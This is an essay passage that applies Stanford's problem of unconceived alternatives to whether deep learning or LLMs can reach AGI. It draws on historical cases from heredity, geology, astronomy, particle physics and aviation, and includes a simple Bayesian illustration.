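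Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, grants that scientists regularly fail to think of their successors' theories. He denies that this is a problem for scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true even about things we cannot observe. He thinks a realist only has to identify the parts of a theory likely to survive when a better one replaces it. He looks for them where scientists know causes in enough detail to manipulate something systematically and get the results they expect. Physicists' experiments on the electron depended on its negative charge, and they all believed in that charge even as they changed their minds about almost everything else about the electron. Similarly, Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought light was a wave in an invisible ether. Physicists gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects and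 how much it lets through.

Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, had already objected to earlier versions of this strategy. To know what to believe today, we need a test that we can apply before a theory is discarded. Afterwards, it is easy to credit the theory's success to the parts we still accept. Stanford found that the tests on offer either ruled out every part of a theory or failed on their own historical examples. Chakravartty's causal test can at least be applied in advance. It also gives sensible results in some of Stanford's main cases, the nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Scientists could not manipulate the particles they proposed, so a careful realist would not have believed much in those particles.

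AI engineers have plenty of causal knowledge of this kind. They can remove a component from a network, retrain it and measure how much worse it does. Such experiments show what the present design needs, but a successor might do the same job in another way. The selective strategy is therefore more helpful for claims about learning machines in general than for claims about LLMs. The next paradigm will quite plausibly still use large amounts of computation to learn from data, but we can be less confident that it will still use the transformer or learn mainly by predicting text.

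Chakravartty calls Stanford's problem a "novel red herring", because an answer to the pessimistic induction along these lines would answer Stanford too. Magnus disagrees, partly because other realist answers to the pessimistic induction, such as the appeal to better testing, do not work against Stanford. He also thinks Stanford's problem explains the failures that are merely counted in the older argument. Following Thomas Kuhn, he suggests that a scientific community makes progress by accepting a shared framework and working out its details. Waiting for a survey of every alternative would be counterproductive, even if such a survey were possible. If Magnus is right, we should expect unconceived alternatives in successful fields as well as struggling ones, and the rapid progress of deep learning is not evidence that its researchers have looked widely for alternatives.

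Magnus rejects Stanford's more sweeping statements, which cast suspicion on nearly all fundamental science. He would apply the argument case by case, and only where scientists rely on elimination and have no good reason to think that they have covered the serious options. For example, we know that gravity bends light from distant stars because astronomers observed our own sun doing it during eclipses, and the sun is a typical star, so they didn't need a list of competing theories. The claim that deep learning has no serious rival meets both conditions. It rests on the failure of other known approaches, and nobody knows how many of the possible learning algorithms researchers have explored.

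### Do researchers search better now?

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber have suggested that scientific communities may have become better at finding alternatives even if individual scientists have not. Today's communities are much larger than those of the nineteenth century, and information moves through them much faster.

Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that the most important changes in the organization of science have worked in the opposite direction. Until the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists were gentlemen with independent means who could pursue whatever eccentric idea they liked. Professional scientists depend on the opinion of their colleagues. Since the Second World War, they have often had to persuade a panel of colleagues to fund a project before starting it, and large laboratories have left younger scientists working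 on their seniors' ideas. Stanford cites figures from the US National Institutes of Health showing that researchers under 40 received more than half of the agency's competitive research awards in 1980 but fewer than 17% by 2003. He also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious medical studies higher when they supported conventional treatments than when they supported unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong.

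The award figures are indirect evidence, since they record who received the money and not how original the projects were. Longer training could account for part of the change. Stanford admits that these pressures are hard to weigh against the benefits of size and diversity. His more convincing reply is that to be safe from unconceived alternatives, a community must come close to finding every alternative, not just search better than its predecessors did. Nobody has shown that any field comes that close.

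AI companies are free of some of these pressures because they can back an unusual project without asking a panel of professors. But Stanford also mentions Kevin Zollman's work on idealized scientific communities, in which faster communication speeds up agreement and makes it more likely that everyone settles on an inferior view too early. AI researchers may be especially prone to this because they share results within days and compare them on common benchmarks. In *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, Dellsén discusses Stanford's further suggestion that people who believe current theories have little reason to encourage radically different ones. If the same is true in AI, researchers who are confident that deep learning has no rival will put less effort into finding one, and the lack of results will then seem to justify their confidence.

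### Turning the argument on itself

In *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi (2016) tries to refute Stanford with a parallel argument. Philosophers have often held views without thinking of serious objections that others later raised. If Stanford's induction about scientists is sound, so is the same induction about philosophers. There are then probably serious objections to Stanford's skepticism that nobody has thought of, so we should not believe that skepticism either.

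Mizrahi's parallel is a good reason to be less sure of Stanford's conclusion, but it does not restore confidence in the theories that Stanford doubts. Someone who learns that both a theory and the case against it may have hidden flaws should end up less certain overall. Likewise, an unknown flaw in the argument for hidden rivals to deep learning would not show that there are no such rivals.

In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi also accuses Stanford of cherry-picking episodes in which scientists missed an alternative and ignoring evidence on the other side. This complaint matters more in practice, because estimating a probability from the historical record requires knowing how often scientists did have the right theory on their list, which a collection of striking failures doesn't show.

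### What counts as a serious alternative

Stanford's argument works only if the alternatives that scientists missed were serious, because scientists in every field ignore countless silly hypotheses without harm. But it is surprisingly hard to say what makes an alternative serious.

Magnus considers a physicist in 1785, when every object that anyone had timed precisely moved slowly enough for Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity to give practically the same answer. Magnus argues that the two theories were still not equally well supported. By the standards of 1785, effects that appear only near the speed of light would have looked like a skeptic's fantasy, and physicists would have been right to ignore them. On this view, relativity became a serious possibility only when later observations gave people a reason to consider it.

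*Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (Sample 2015) describes two replies that Stanford made to critics like Magnus. The first is that he chose cases in which the scientists who missed an idea belonged to the same period and shared the same assumptions as those who proposed it. The second is that even if the assumptions of an age explain why people missed an idea, our own age has assumptions too, and they presumably hide other ideas from us. The second reply seems right, but it doesn't show that our present evidence supports the ideas hidden from us.

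*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) examines the difficulty more systematically. One option is to call a theory relevant if it is objectively probable. But scientists later abandoned most of the theories on Stanford's list, such as the phlogiston theory of burning, and as far as we know these are false. Each field then supplies only one relevant alternative that earlier scientists missed, the current theory, which leaves very little history to generalize from. Asking what today's scientists find plausible leads to the same result. The remaining option is to ask whether scientists of the time would have found the later theory plausible if someone had shown it to them. This keeps the examples, but a historian must then judge each case, such as how an eighteenth-century physicist would have reacted to quantum mechanics without the experiments that led to it.

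Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, adds that words such as "likely" and "reasonable" have no sharp boundary, so we cannot say exactly when scientists have considered enough possibilities. These weaknesses are much less serious for an argument about methods than for one about theories.

### From theories to methods

A method for building AI is a serious alternative if it would reach AGI with the computers, data and money that people have. This condition is clear even though we may not know which methods meet it, and it does not depend on what experts find plausible. It also makes the historical record more useful, because a displaced technology that worked can count as a genuine alternative, while a refuted theory such as that of phlogiston cannot. Sailing ships crossed oceans before steamships replaced them, and steamships did so before diesel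 engines replaced steam, so a history with several changes of method contains several examples.

The condition about resources matters because some methods are known long before anyone can use them. A learning algorithm that needed a 2026 data center was not a serious rival in 1970, even if someone had already written it down. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* similarly argues that scientists may know a theory's central idea but neglect it because nobody has thought of the additional hypotheses that would make it plausible.

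Frost-Arnold argues in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* that Stanford leaves out some of the best evidence by concentrating on ideas that nobody had conceived. The astronomer Ptolemy considered whether the Earth rotates and argued against it. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed a theory of gases very similar to the modern one, about a century before it became widely accepted. Bernoulli's theory was a neglected alternative, a rival that people knew about but dismissed or could not yet make work. Whether something could overtake LLMs depends on neglected alternatives as well as unconceived ones, because a past failure may have ruled out only an early, poorly equipped version of an idea.

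A standard objection to Stanford's kind of doubt also fails for methods. Peter Lipton doubted that scientists could be good at ranking the theories in front of them and yet have no idea whether the true one was among them. He argued that ranking theories well requires background theories that are already approximately true, so a skeptic who accepts that scientists rank well must also accept that their background theories are approximately true. Ranking methods requires much less. A timekeeper can tell which of eight runners is the fastest without knowing whether a faster one stayed at home. Similarly, researchers can establish that the transformer beats its known competitors on a set of tests while knowing almost nothing about the methods they have not tried.

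A rival to deep learning could be excellent without making deep learning any less capable of reaching AGI, whereas Newton's theory must be false if a rival to it is true.

The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with propellers, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. Someone making Stanford's argument in 1903 could have warned that engineers had surely not thought of every way to push an aircraft through the air. The warning would have been correct, and it would have refuted the claim that only propellers could achieve powered flight. But propellers were sufficient for powered flight, and they achieved it 36 years before jets, which were the better method.

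Unconceived alternatives therefore threaten both the necessity claim and the first-arrival claim. The necessity claim is false if any other method would work, even if nobody ever discovers it. For the first-arrival claim to be false, somebody has to find such a method, develop it and reach AGI with it before deep learning does. Stanford's induction gives no estimate of how long that takes. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Someone who predicted in 1700 that an unimagined theory would one day replace Newton's would have been right, but would have had to wait two centuries. Similarly, a prediction that something will eventually replace LLMs could be correct but give us little information about which kind of system will be the first AGI.

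The existence of another method does not affect whether deep learning is sufficient for AGI, because that depends on deep learning and the task.

### When more rivals are good news

Learning that a rival method works can still affect how confident we should be in the sufficiency claim, because it is evidence about how hard the task is. If many different methods can reach AGI, the problem is probably not very hard, which makes it more likely that the current paradigm can solve it too.

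This violates assumption A4 in the model by Dawid and colleagues, that T does not become more likely as the number of alternatives grows. The assumption is reasonable when T is the first-arrival claim or the claim that a theory is true, but it can fail when T is the claim that the current paradigm is sufficient.

Suppose that there are only two approaches, the current paradigm and one other, and that AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. If it is easy, each approach has a 0.8 chance of being able to reach AGI. If it is hard, each has a 0.1 chance. Once we know how hard the problem is, the success of one approach gives no further information about the other. The probability that the current paradigm is sufficient is then the average of 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.45. Now suppose we learn that the other approach would work. Bayes' rule gives

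P(current works | other works) = (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.45 ≈ 0.72.

If we learn instead that the other approach would not work, the probability falls to about 0.23. In this example, an additional workable rival makes it more likely that deep learning is sufficient, which is the opposite of the model's assumption.

A failed search then has the opposite effect too. Suppose researchers had a 0.5 chance of finding the other approach if it would work, but found nothing.

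| What we learn | Probability that the current paradigm is sufficient |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 |
| The other approach would work | 0.72 |
| The other approach would not work | 0.23 |
| Researchers looked for a working alternative and found none | 0.37 |

The failed search lowers the probability from 0.45 to 0.37, because it suggests that AGI is hard to reach by any route. The fact that nothing else has come close may therefore be some reason to doubt that deep learning can reach AGI, rather than a reason to think it must.

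The size of this effect depends on how much we know about the current paradigm directly. Suppose that, based on its own record, we already give it a 0.9 chance of being sufficient if the problem is easy and a 0.8 chance if it is hard. The same failed search then lowers the overall probability only from 0.85 to 0.84. People who have good direct evidence for deep learning can mostly ignore the failures of other approaches when judging whether deep learning is sufficient.

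A rival's success could also count against sufficiency. If the rival worked because of some ingredient that LLMs lack, we might conclude that the ingredient is essential. The human brain can be used as evidence for either side. It shows that some physical process of learning produces general intelligence, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to produce it by other means. But Byrnes takes the brain to show what LLMs are missing. Which reading is better depends on what the brain does differently from LLMs, and we can't learn that just from the existence of a second route to general intelligence.

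### Unconceived obstacles

The threat to the sufficiency claim is an unconceived obstacle in the paradigm itself. Propellers, for example, have a limit that made no difference at the speeds the Wright brothers flew. A propeller's blade tips rotate as well as move forward with the aircraft, so they travel through the air faster than the aircraft does and pass the speed of sound first. Shock waves then form, drag rises steeply, and the propeller wastes more and more of the engine's power. The first piloted aircraft to break the sound barrier in level flight, in 1947, had a rocket engine.

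Propellers would have struggled near the speed of sound even if nobody had ever invented rockets or jets. People would just have flown more slowly. The example also shows that whether a limitation is an obstacle depends on the goal. Propellers were good enough for flight but a poor choice for supersonic flight. Deep learning could likewise be good enough for AGI as this report defines it but fall short of superintelligence.

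Part of the case that deep learning will reach general intelligence rests on ruling out possible obstacles, so Stanford's first premise applies to it. Sevilla and colleagues could list the main physical limits on larger training runs, but nobody knows all the limits on what the resulting models could do.

The rest of the case extrapolates that models will probably keep improving with scale because they have done so steadily so far. Stanford calls inferences of this sort projective and trusts them more than eliminative ones, because they extend an observed pattern and don't require a list of competitors. Frost-Arnold responds that projective inferences have their own history of failure, in which people extended a pattern beyond the range they had observed without realizing that another variable mattered there. Frost-Arnold calls this the problem of "unconceived relevant variables", and it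 describes what could go wrong with scaling more closely than Stanford's own problem does.

One of Frost-Arnold's examples comes from the physics of motion. For centuries physicists assumed that speeds simply add up. If a passenger walks forward at speed u on a ship that moves at speed v, someone on the shore should measure u + v. According to special relativity, the correct result is

w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

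where c is the speed of light. If both speeds are 30 kilometers per second, about as fast as the Earth travels around the sun, simple addition is wrong by one part in a hundred million. If both are half the speed of light, simple addition gives c, while the true result is 0.8c. Physicists could have tested the old rule many thousands of times at ordinary speeds without ever seeing a hint of the problem, because the variable that mattered, the size of the speeds compared with c, had never been large enough to show.

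A scaling curve could fail in the same way. It might hold over many tenfold increases in computation and then bend because of something that did not matter at smaller scales. The error could also keep falling as predicted while the abilities people care about stop improving. By definition, nobody can name an unconceived obstacle to AGI. Once someone names a candidate, such as the inability of LLMs to keep learning after release, researchers can study it and try to remove it.

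The comparison with physics is limited because engineers can change a design that runs into an obstacle, while physicists can't change whether relativity is true. An unconceived obstacle would therefore make the sufficiency claim false only if no change within the paradigm could get around it. Which changes count as within the paradigm depends on whether the paradigm is LLMs or all of deep learning. A limit on learning from text could stop LLMs without affecting other deep networks, but a limit on gradient descent would be much more serious because deep networks are generally trained with it.

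An obstacle to deep learning can also help a rival reach general intelligence first. If deep learning stalled for ten years, its rivals would have ten more years to catch up, and researchers and investors would have a much stronger reason to look for them.

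## When established sciences missed the theory that replaced theirs

Stanford takes most of his evidence from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, but geologists, astronomers and engineers have made similar mistakes. Some had not conceived of the better idea, and others had neglected it. Other researchers saw no alternative and were right, and their cases matter just as much for judging deep learning.

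### Three theories of heredity

Charles Darwin published his theory of heredity, which he called pangenesis, in 1868. He proposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules, which multiply, circulate and gather in the reproductive organs, and then direct the growth of the offspring's body. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, whose gemmules they receive, and why an ancestor's features can reappear, since gemmules could lie dormant for generations. It also explained how a change in a parent's body could pass to the children, which Darwin believed happened.

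In his theory of heredity, pangenesis, Darwin assumed that the parent's body makes the material that makes the child's body. Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that the crucial idea Darwin lacked was that parent and child could resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, as two photographs look alike because they come from one negative. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed one in the 1870s, but Darwin still did not see that it could explain the facts as well as his own. One of Darwin's friends, who had spent more than five years on experiments to test pangenesis, later wrote that Darwin had been aware of the other possibility and wanted to rule it out. If so, even Darwin's case is closer to neglect of a known alternative than Stanford's account suggests. The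 age of pangenesis may be part of the explanation. According to *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010), Darwin first worked it out in the 1840s, and by 1868 it no longer fitted the newer science of cells.

Galton was at first enthusiastic about pangenesis. He transfused blood between rabbits to see whether gemmules from the donors would affect the recipients' offspring, and found no effect. He then proposed that a fertilized egg contains a stock of hereditary germs, which he named the stirp. Pearson quotes his definition in *Life of Francis Galton*, which says that the stirp receives nothing further from the parents except nourishment. Galton argued that the stirp must hold many more germs than ever develop, because people pass on family traits that they do not have themselves. In his account, a few germs develop into the body, and the undeveloped ones supply the next generation.

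This was the common-cause idea that Darwin had missed, but Galton missed an alternative too. In *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Stanford finds that Galton assumed each germ grew into a particular part of the body, always with the same result. He did not consider that hereditary material might direct development from within the cell, with effects that depend on other hereditary material and on the surroundings. Himalayan rabbits, for example, carry a gene for dark fur that works only at low temperatures, so their fur is dark on the ears, feet and nose, which are cooler, and white elsewhere.

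August Weismann, a German biologist, published the most elaborate of the three theories in 1892. He called the hereditary substance in the reproductive cells the germ-plasm. He wanted to explain how one fertilized egg produces muscle, nerve and skin. He could not see what would make cells different if they all received the same germ-plasm, so he concluded that it breaks up as the embryo grows, until each cell has only the part that determines its own type. Stanford argues that Weismann thought of the germ-plasm as a supply that development uses up, and never imagined that a cell could use it repeatedly without losing any. In fact, nearly all cells keep the full set of genes and differ in which ones are active. John Gurdon demonstrated this in 1962, when he grew frogs from the nuclei of tadpoles' intestinal cells.

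But a rough form of the right idea was already in print. In 1889 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries had proposed that every nucleus contains a complete set of hereditary particles, most of them inactive. Weismann discussed de Vries's theory in his book, so he knew of this alternative but neglected it.

Votsis objects that these three theories, all from one field, are too few to support a conclusion about all of science, and that their explanations had little evidence behind them. Weismann's best prediction was that reproductive cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material, but Edouard van Beneden had already observed the cell division that halves it.

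In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl add that biologists never accepted pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it united many facts better than any earlier attempt, but complained that nobody had shown that gemmules existed. The botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in the theory, including the gemmules themselves and their power to multiply. The scientific community therefore did not share Darwin's mistaken private confidence in the theory. This is a serious objection to Stanford, because the confidence that matters in science is usually that of a whole field.

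Novick and Scholl then follow the study of heredity into the twentieth century, when it succeeded. They argue that biologists stopped trying to infer the cause of heredity from how well it would explain the facts, and looked for ways to detect and change it. Calvin Bridges studied fruit flies in which a mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate. A white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father normally have red-eyed daughters and white-eyed sons, but a few of these daughters had white eyes and a few sons had red. Under the microscope, Bridges found that the white-eyed daughters had received both X chromosomes from their mother. They had the same parents as their red-eyed sisters and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, so the chromosome had to be the cause of the difference in eye color.

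In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another. Skeptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. Avery's group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA stopped the effect, and later extracts contained no more than 0.02% protein. Some biologists still imagined ways protein could be involved, but these were specific possibilities that further experiments could test. The extract would still transform the bacteria whatever biologists might later learn about the mechanism. Novick and Scholl conclude that direct evidence of this kind leaves much less room for unconceived alternatives, though it does not eliminate them.

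### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the age of the Earth from the rate at which it loses heat. He assumed that the Earth had solidified at a uniform temperature T and had since cooled only by conduction through solid rock. Near the surface, the temperature should then rise with depth at the rate

G = T / √(πκt),

where t is the time since the Earth solidified and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. The older the Earth is, the more slowly the temperature rises with depth. Measurements underground gave a rise of about 1°F for every 50 feet. With T at 7,000°F and κ at 400 square feet per year, Kelvin obtained an age of about 98 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years because the values were uncertain, and by 1897 he had narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million.

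Many geologists thought they needed more time to account for the rocks and fossils, but few could find fault with Kelvin's physics. He also had a second argument that seemed to confirm the first. The best energy source he could find for the sun was gravity, which would heat the sun as its material fell together, and he concluded that the sun had probably not shone for as long as 100 million years. He wrote in his essay on the sun that people could not expect sunlight for many millions of years more unless there were "sources now unknown to us".

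John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, published a different criticism in 1895. He accepted Kelvin's mathematics but questioned the assumption that heat moves through the whole Earth as slowly as it does through surface rock. If it does, only about the outermost 100 kilometers can have cooled much in 100 million years, and the heat below is too deep to affect the surface. But if the interior is partly fluid, it can carry heat upward and keep the outer layer hot underneath, so the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface can last much longer. Perry found that the Earth might be two or three billion years old. Kelvin conceded in a letter that his upper limit should perhaps have been 4 billion years instead of 400 million, but he continued to favor a young Earth, partly because of his argument about the sun.

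Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radium continually gives off heat. The next year Ernest Rutherford told an audience that included Kelvin that this was the kind of new heat source Kelvin had allowed for. But Kelvin's serious mistake about the Earth was the one Perry had identified, and the usual story that radioactivity refuted Kelvin by supplying the missing heat is mostly wrong. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter showed in 2007 that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's solid Earth hardly changes the estimate, because heat produced deep inside still has no time to reach the surface.

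Radioactivity did persuade scientists to abandon Kelvin's estimate, but mainly because it gave them a way to date rocks. Uranium turns into lead at a steady rate, so the proportion of lead in a mineral indicates its age. In 1907 Bertram Boltwood used this method to date some minerals to more than a billion years. Kelvin's argument about the sun failed later, when physicists realized that nuclear fusion powers the sun.

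No one had conceived of nuclear energy in 1862, but Perry proposed a flowing interior in 1895 and scientists neglected it. Kelvin had clearly stated the proviso that something unknown might exist, yet he still narrowed his range for the Earth's age, which shows how little such an admission helps. His most important error about the Earth was in an assumption he had written down himself.

### Neptune and Vulcan

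By the 1840s, astronomers knew Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted. A few wondered whether the law of gravity might be different so far from the sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed instead that the law was correct and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where the planet had to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on his first night of searching.

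In 1859 Le Verrier found a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and it was moving 38 arcseconds per century faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing such a planet cross the sun, Le Verrier believed him, and the planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, when the sun's glare would not hide it, but Vulcan does not exist.

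In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with general relativity, which replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. In this theory, the closest point of an orbit moves forward on each revolution by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the average of the planet's greatest and least distances from the sun, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury, this comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 per century, which matched the best measurements of the time. For Uranus, the effect over a century is thousands of times smaller, so Newton's theory was good enough to find Neptune.

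Astronomers had considered changing Newton's law to explain Mercury's orbit. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce the observed motion if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. So astronomers knew that Newton might be wrong, but they had not conceived of general relativity, the theory that replaced his.

In 1859, Le Verrier had no good way of knowing that an unseen planet would fail to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. He was applying the same theory and skill that had led to the discovery of Neptune. When an LLM fails at something, researchers can likewise keep the paradigm and look for a missing component, such as better memory, or they can conclude that the paradigm is wrong. Successful past repairs make the first choice reasonable, but they are weaker evidence for it if the new failure has a different kind of cause.

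### A case where the lack of alternatives was a good guide

Physicists proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964. It explains how the particles that carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, can have mass without making the theory of that force inconsistent. Dawid and colleagues note that the no-alternatives argument for the mechanism did not settle whether there was one Higgs field or several, or whether the Higgs particle was elementary or made of smaller parts. The Large Hadron Collider found a Higgs particle in 2012.

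The physicists were relying on more than a failed search for rivals. They could calculate that, without a Higgs particle or something else to do its job, the theory would break down at energies of about one trillion electronvolts, giving some collisions a probability above 100%. The collider could reach those energies, so they expected to discover something new even if the Higgs mechanism was wrong. They had also worked for decades on alternatives such as technicolor, in which a new strong force does the job of an elementary Higgs field. By 2012 precise measurements had made the simplest versions of technicolor look unlikely.

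Many of the same physicists also expected the collider to find the partner particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry. They thought supersymmetry was the most natural way to explain why the Higgs particle is not enormously heavier. No calculation showed that the current theory would break down without these partners, and the collider's first runs found none. The two predictions came from largely the same people, with similar training, so the quality of the researchers cannot explain why only one succeeded.

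### The turbojet

Engineers in the 1920s had good reasons to think that aircraft would continue to use piston engines and propellers, which were improving quickly. The known alternative, jet propulsion, looked much worse. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards concluded that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller, and that its machinery would be heavier and more complicated. He was probably right for the engines and speeds he considered.

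The turbojet was already a known idea. It compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to turn a turbine, which drives the compressor, and to push the aircraft forward. Maxime Guillaume had patented a design in France in 1921, but nobody could yet build an efficient enough compressor or a turbine that would survive the heat. In 1926 Alan Arnold Griffith of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment showed that compressors and turbines would work much better with blades shaped like wings. He wanted to use a gas turbine engine to drive a propeller.

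Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, started instead from what future aircraft would need. In a 1928 thesis, he argued that they would fly very fast at great heights, where the thin air causes less drag, and that propellers and piston engines would not suit them. He applied for a turbojet patent in 1930, but the Air Ministry showed no interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the renewal fee. He found private backers and ran his first engine in 1937. Hans von Ohain started later, in Germany, but with the support of the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel he got a jet into the air first, in 1939.

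The historian Edward Constant called the problem that Whittle saw a "presumptive anomaly". Aerodynamic theory implied that the existing technology would fail under conditions that engineers expected to reach, although it had not failed yet. About a decade before the first jet flew, some engineers could predict the limit of the propeller and the kind of machine that would overcome it. The turbojet was a neglected alternative, which most experts dismissed because they judged it by the performance of early designs at the speeds of existing aircraft. Piston engines remained useful long after jets had proved better at high speed, and most long-distance airliners still used them in the mid-1950s.

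### How often does this happen?

Mizrahi's complaint about cherry-picking also applies to the cases above. To estimate how often experts miss a serious alternative, we would need a fair sample of times when they thought there was none.

Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked cases with random samples, although his target was the older pessimistic induction rather than Stanford's argument. In his first attempt, described in the blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), he searched for the word "theory" in dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and in a reference work on the history of modern science. He drew 40 of the 124 results at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of these theories, or 27% if the debated ones are included.

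In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi repeated the exercise with a wider search. He searched three reference works for "theory", "entity" and "posit", found 1,046 entries and again drew 40 at random. Scientists still accept 32 of the 40, still debate five, and have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis). Because the sample is small, the share of abandoned entries among all 1,046 could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%, but it is clearly not a majority.

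These samples are better than a list of famous failures, but they measure the share of discarded theories in reference works, not among all the theories scientists have accepted. As the blog post points out, most of the sources describe current science, and a dictionary of current chemistry has little reason to include theories that chemists gave up. Suppose that scientists in some field have accepted 100 theories and later discarded 60 of them. If a reference work lists all 40 survivors but only one in ten of the discarded theories, it will contain 46 theories, six of them discarded. A random sample from it would suggest a failure rate of about 13%, when the true rate is 60%. Mizrahi replies that the reference works do include some discarded ideas, such as phlogiston and caloric, the supposed substance of heat. But these examples don't show that the books include discarded theories as often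 as surviving ones.

Many of the sampled entries are also not theories that could have had a rival in Stanford's sense. The 32 accepted entries include "ion", "oxidation" and "ionization energy". Ionization energy is a quantity chemists can measure, so we learn little from its survival about whether scientists are good at thinking of alternative explanations.

Mizrahi also searched recent journal articles for things that scientists "posit". In samples of 50 results each, he found 32 current posits in the life sciences and 42 in physics. He compared these counts with the philosopher Larry Laudan's well-known list of 12 abandoned theories. The comparison is not informative, because articles published since the early 1980s refer mostly to things that scientists accepted at the time, and because Laudan never tried to list every failure.

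The age of the failed theories is a more interesting problem for the pessimists. Mizrahi cites Ludwig Fahrbach's calculation that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than 100 years ago, in a period that accounts for only about the first 5% of all scientific work. Scientists may have improved since then. But Newton's theory looked secure for longer than most of today's sciences have existed, and the blog post notes that newer theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence.

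Even an accurate count of discarded theories could mislead. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* mentions the "turnover fallacy", which Marc Lange identified in 2002. Suppose that nine fields each found a lasting theory at the first attempt, while a tenth discarded 20 theories and is now on its twenty-first. Scientists have discarded two-thirds of the theories they ever held (20 of 30), but at least nine of the ten current theories are correct. The paper concludes that a pessimistic argument can work for a particular field, such as medicine, but that we cannot combine such arguments into a conclusion about science as a whole. If so, AI's own record is more relevant to deep learning than the record of physics or biology.

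A better sample would start with past moments rather than surviving theories. A historian could choose fields and years at random, look up which theory or method was dominant and whether experts saw any serious rival, and then check what happened over the next 50 years. They would also record whether anyone had already proposed the eventual successor. Neither of Mizrahi's samples is like this, so neither gives a rate we could apply to deep learning.

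### What separates the failures from the successes

Without a reliable rate, we can still compare the circumstances. The table lists the ideas that the experts lacked or rejected.

| Case | The missing idea | Had anyone proposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin, 1868 | Parent and child grow from shared material | Yes, Galton in the 1870s |
| Galton, 1870s | The effect of hereditary material depends on circumstances | Apparently not |
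| Weismann, 1892 | Every cell keeps the full set and uses part of it | Yes, de Vries in outline |
| Kelvin on the Earth | The interior flows and carries heat upward | Yes, Perry in 1895 |
| Kelvin on the sun | Nuclear fusion | No |
| Le Verrier, 1859 | General relativity | No |
| Aircraft engineers, 1920s | An efficient turbojet | Yes, but nobody could build one |

In more than half of these cases, someone proposed the missing idea before the field accepted it, or even before the experts made their mistake. Frost-Arnold gives further examples. Eighteenth-century supporters of caloric had read earlier scientists who thought that heat was the motion of particles. They rejected the idea partly because heat can cross a vacuum, which contains no particles to pass the motion along. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift long before most geologists accepted it. The proportion may be inflated,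 because historians who look for forerunners usually find some, and an early sketch can seem closer to the final theory in hindsight than it was. But it suggests that dismissed ideas are a good place to look for a successor to the current paradigm.

The successes in genetics depended on experiments in which researchers could isolate the supposed cause and observe what it did. Darwin could not do this with gemmules, and Kelvin could not do it with the Earth's interior. AI researchers can build a model, test it and show that it can write a working program or prove a theorem, whatever the correct explanation of its success turns out to be. This makes claims about what deep learning can already do very secure. The sufficiency claim is less secure, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

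Kelvin and Le Verrier went wrong when they applied a well-tested theory to conditions where nobody had tested it. People who extend a scaling curve to AGI take the same risk. Developers train larger models every year, so a mistake should show up sooner than it did for Kelvin. But people do not always give up a belief when its prediction fails. Astronomers could explain each unsuccessful search for Vulcan by saying that the planet was small and close to the sun, and supporters of scaling can say that a disappointing model was still too small. Those supporters could guard against this by stating in advance which result would change their minds.

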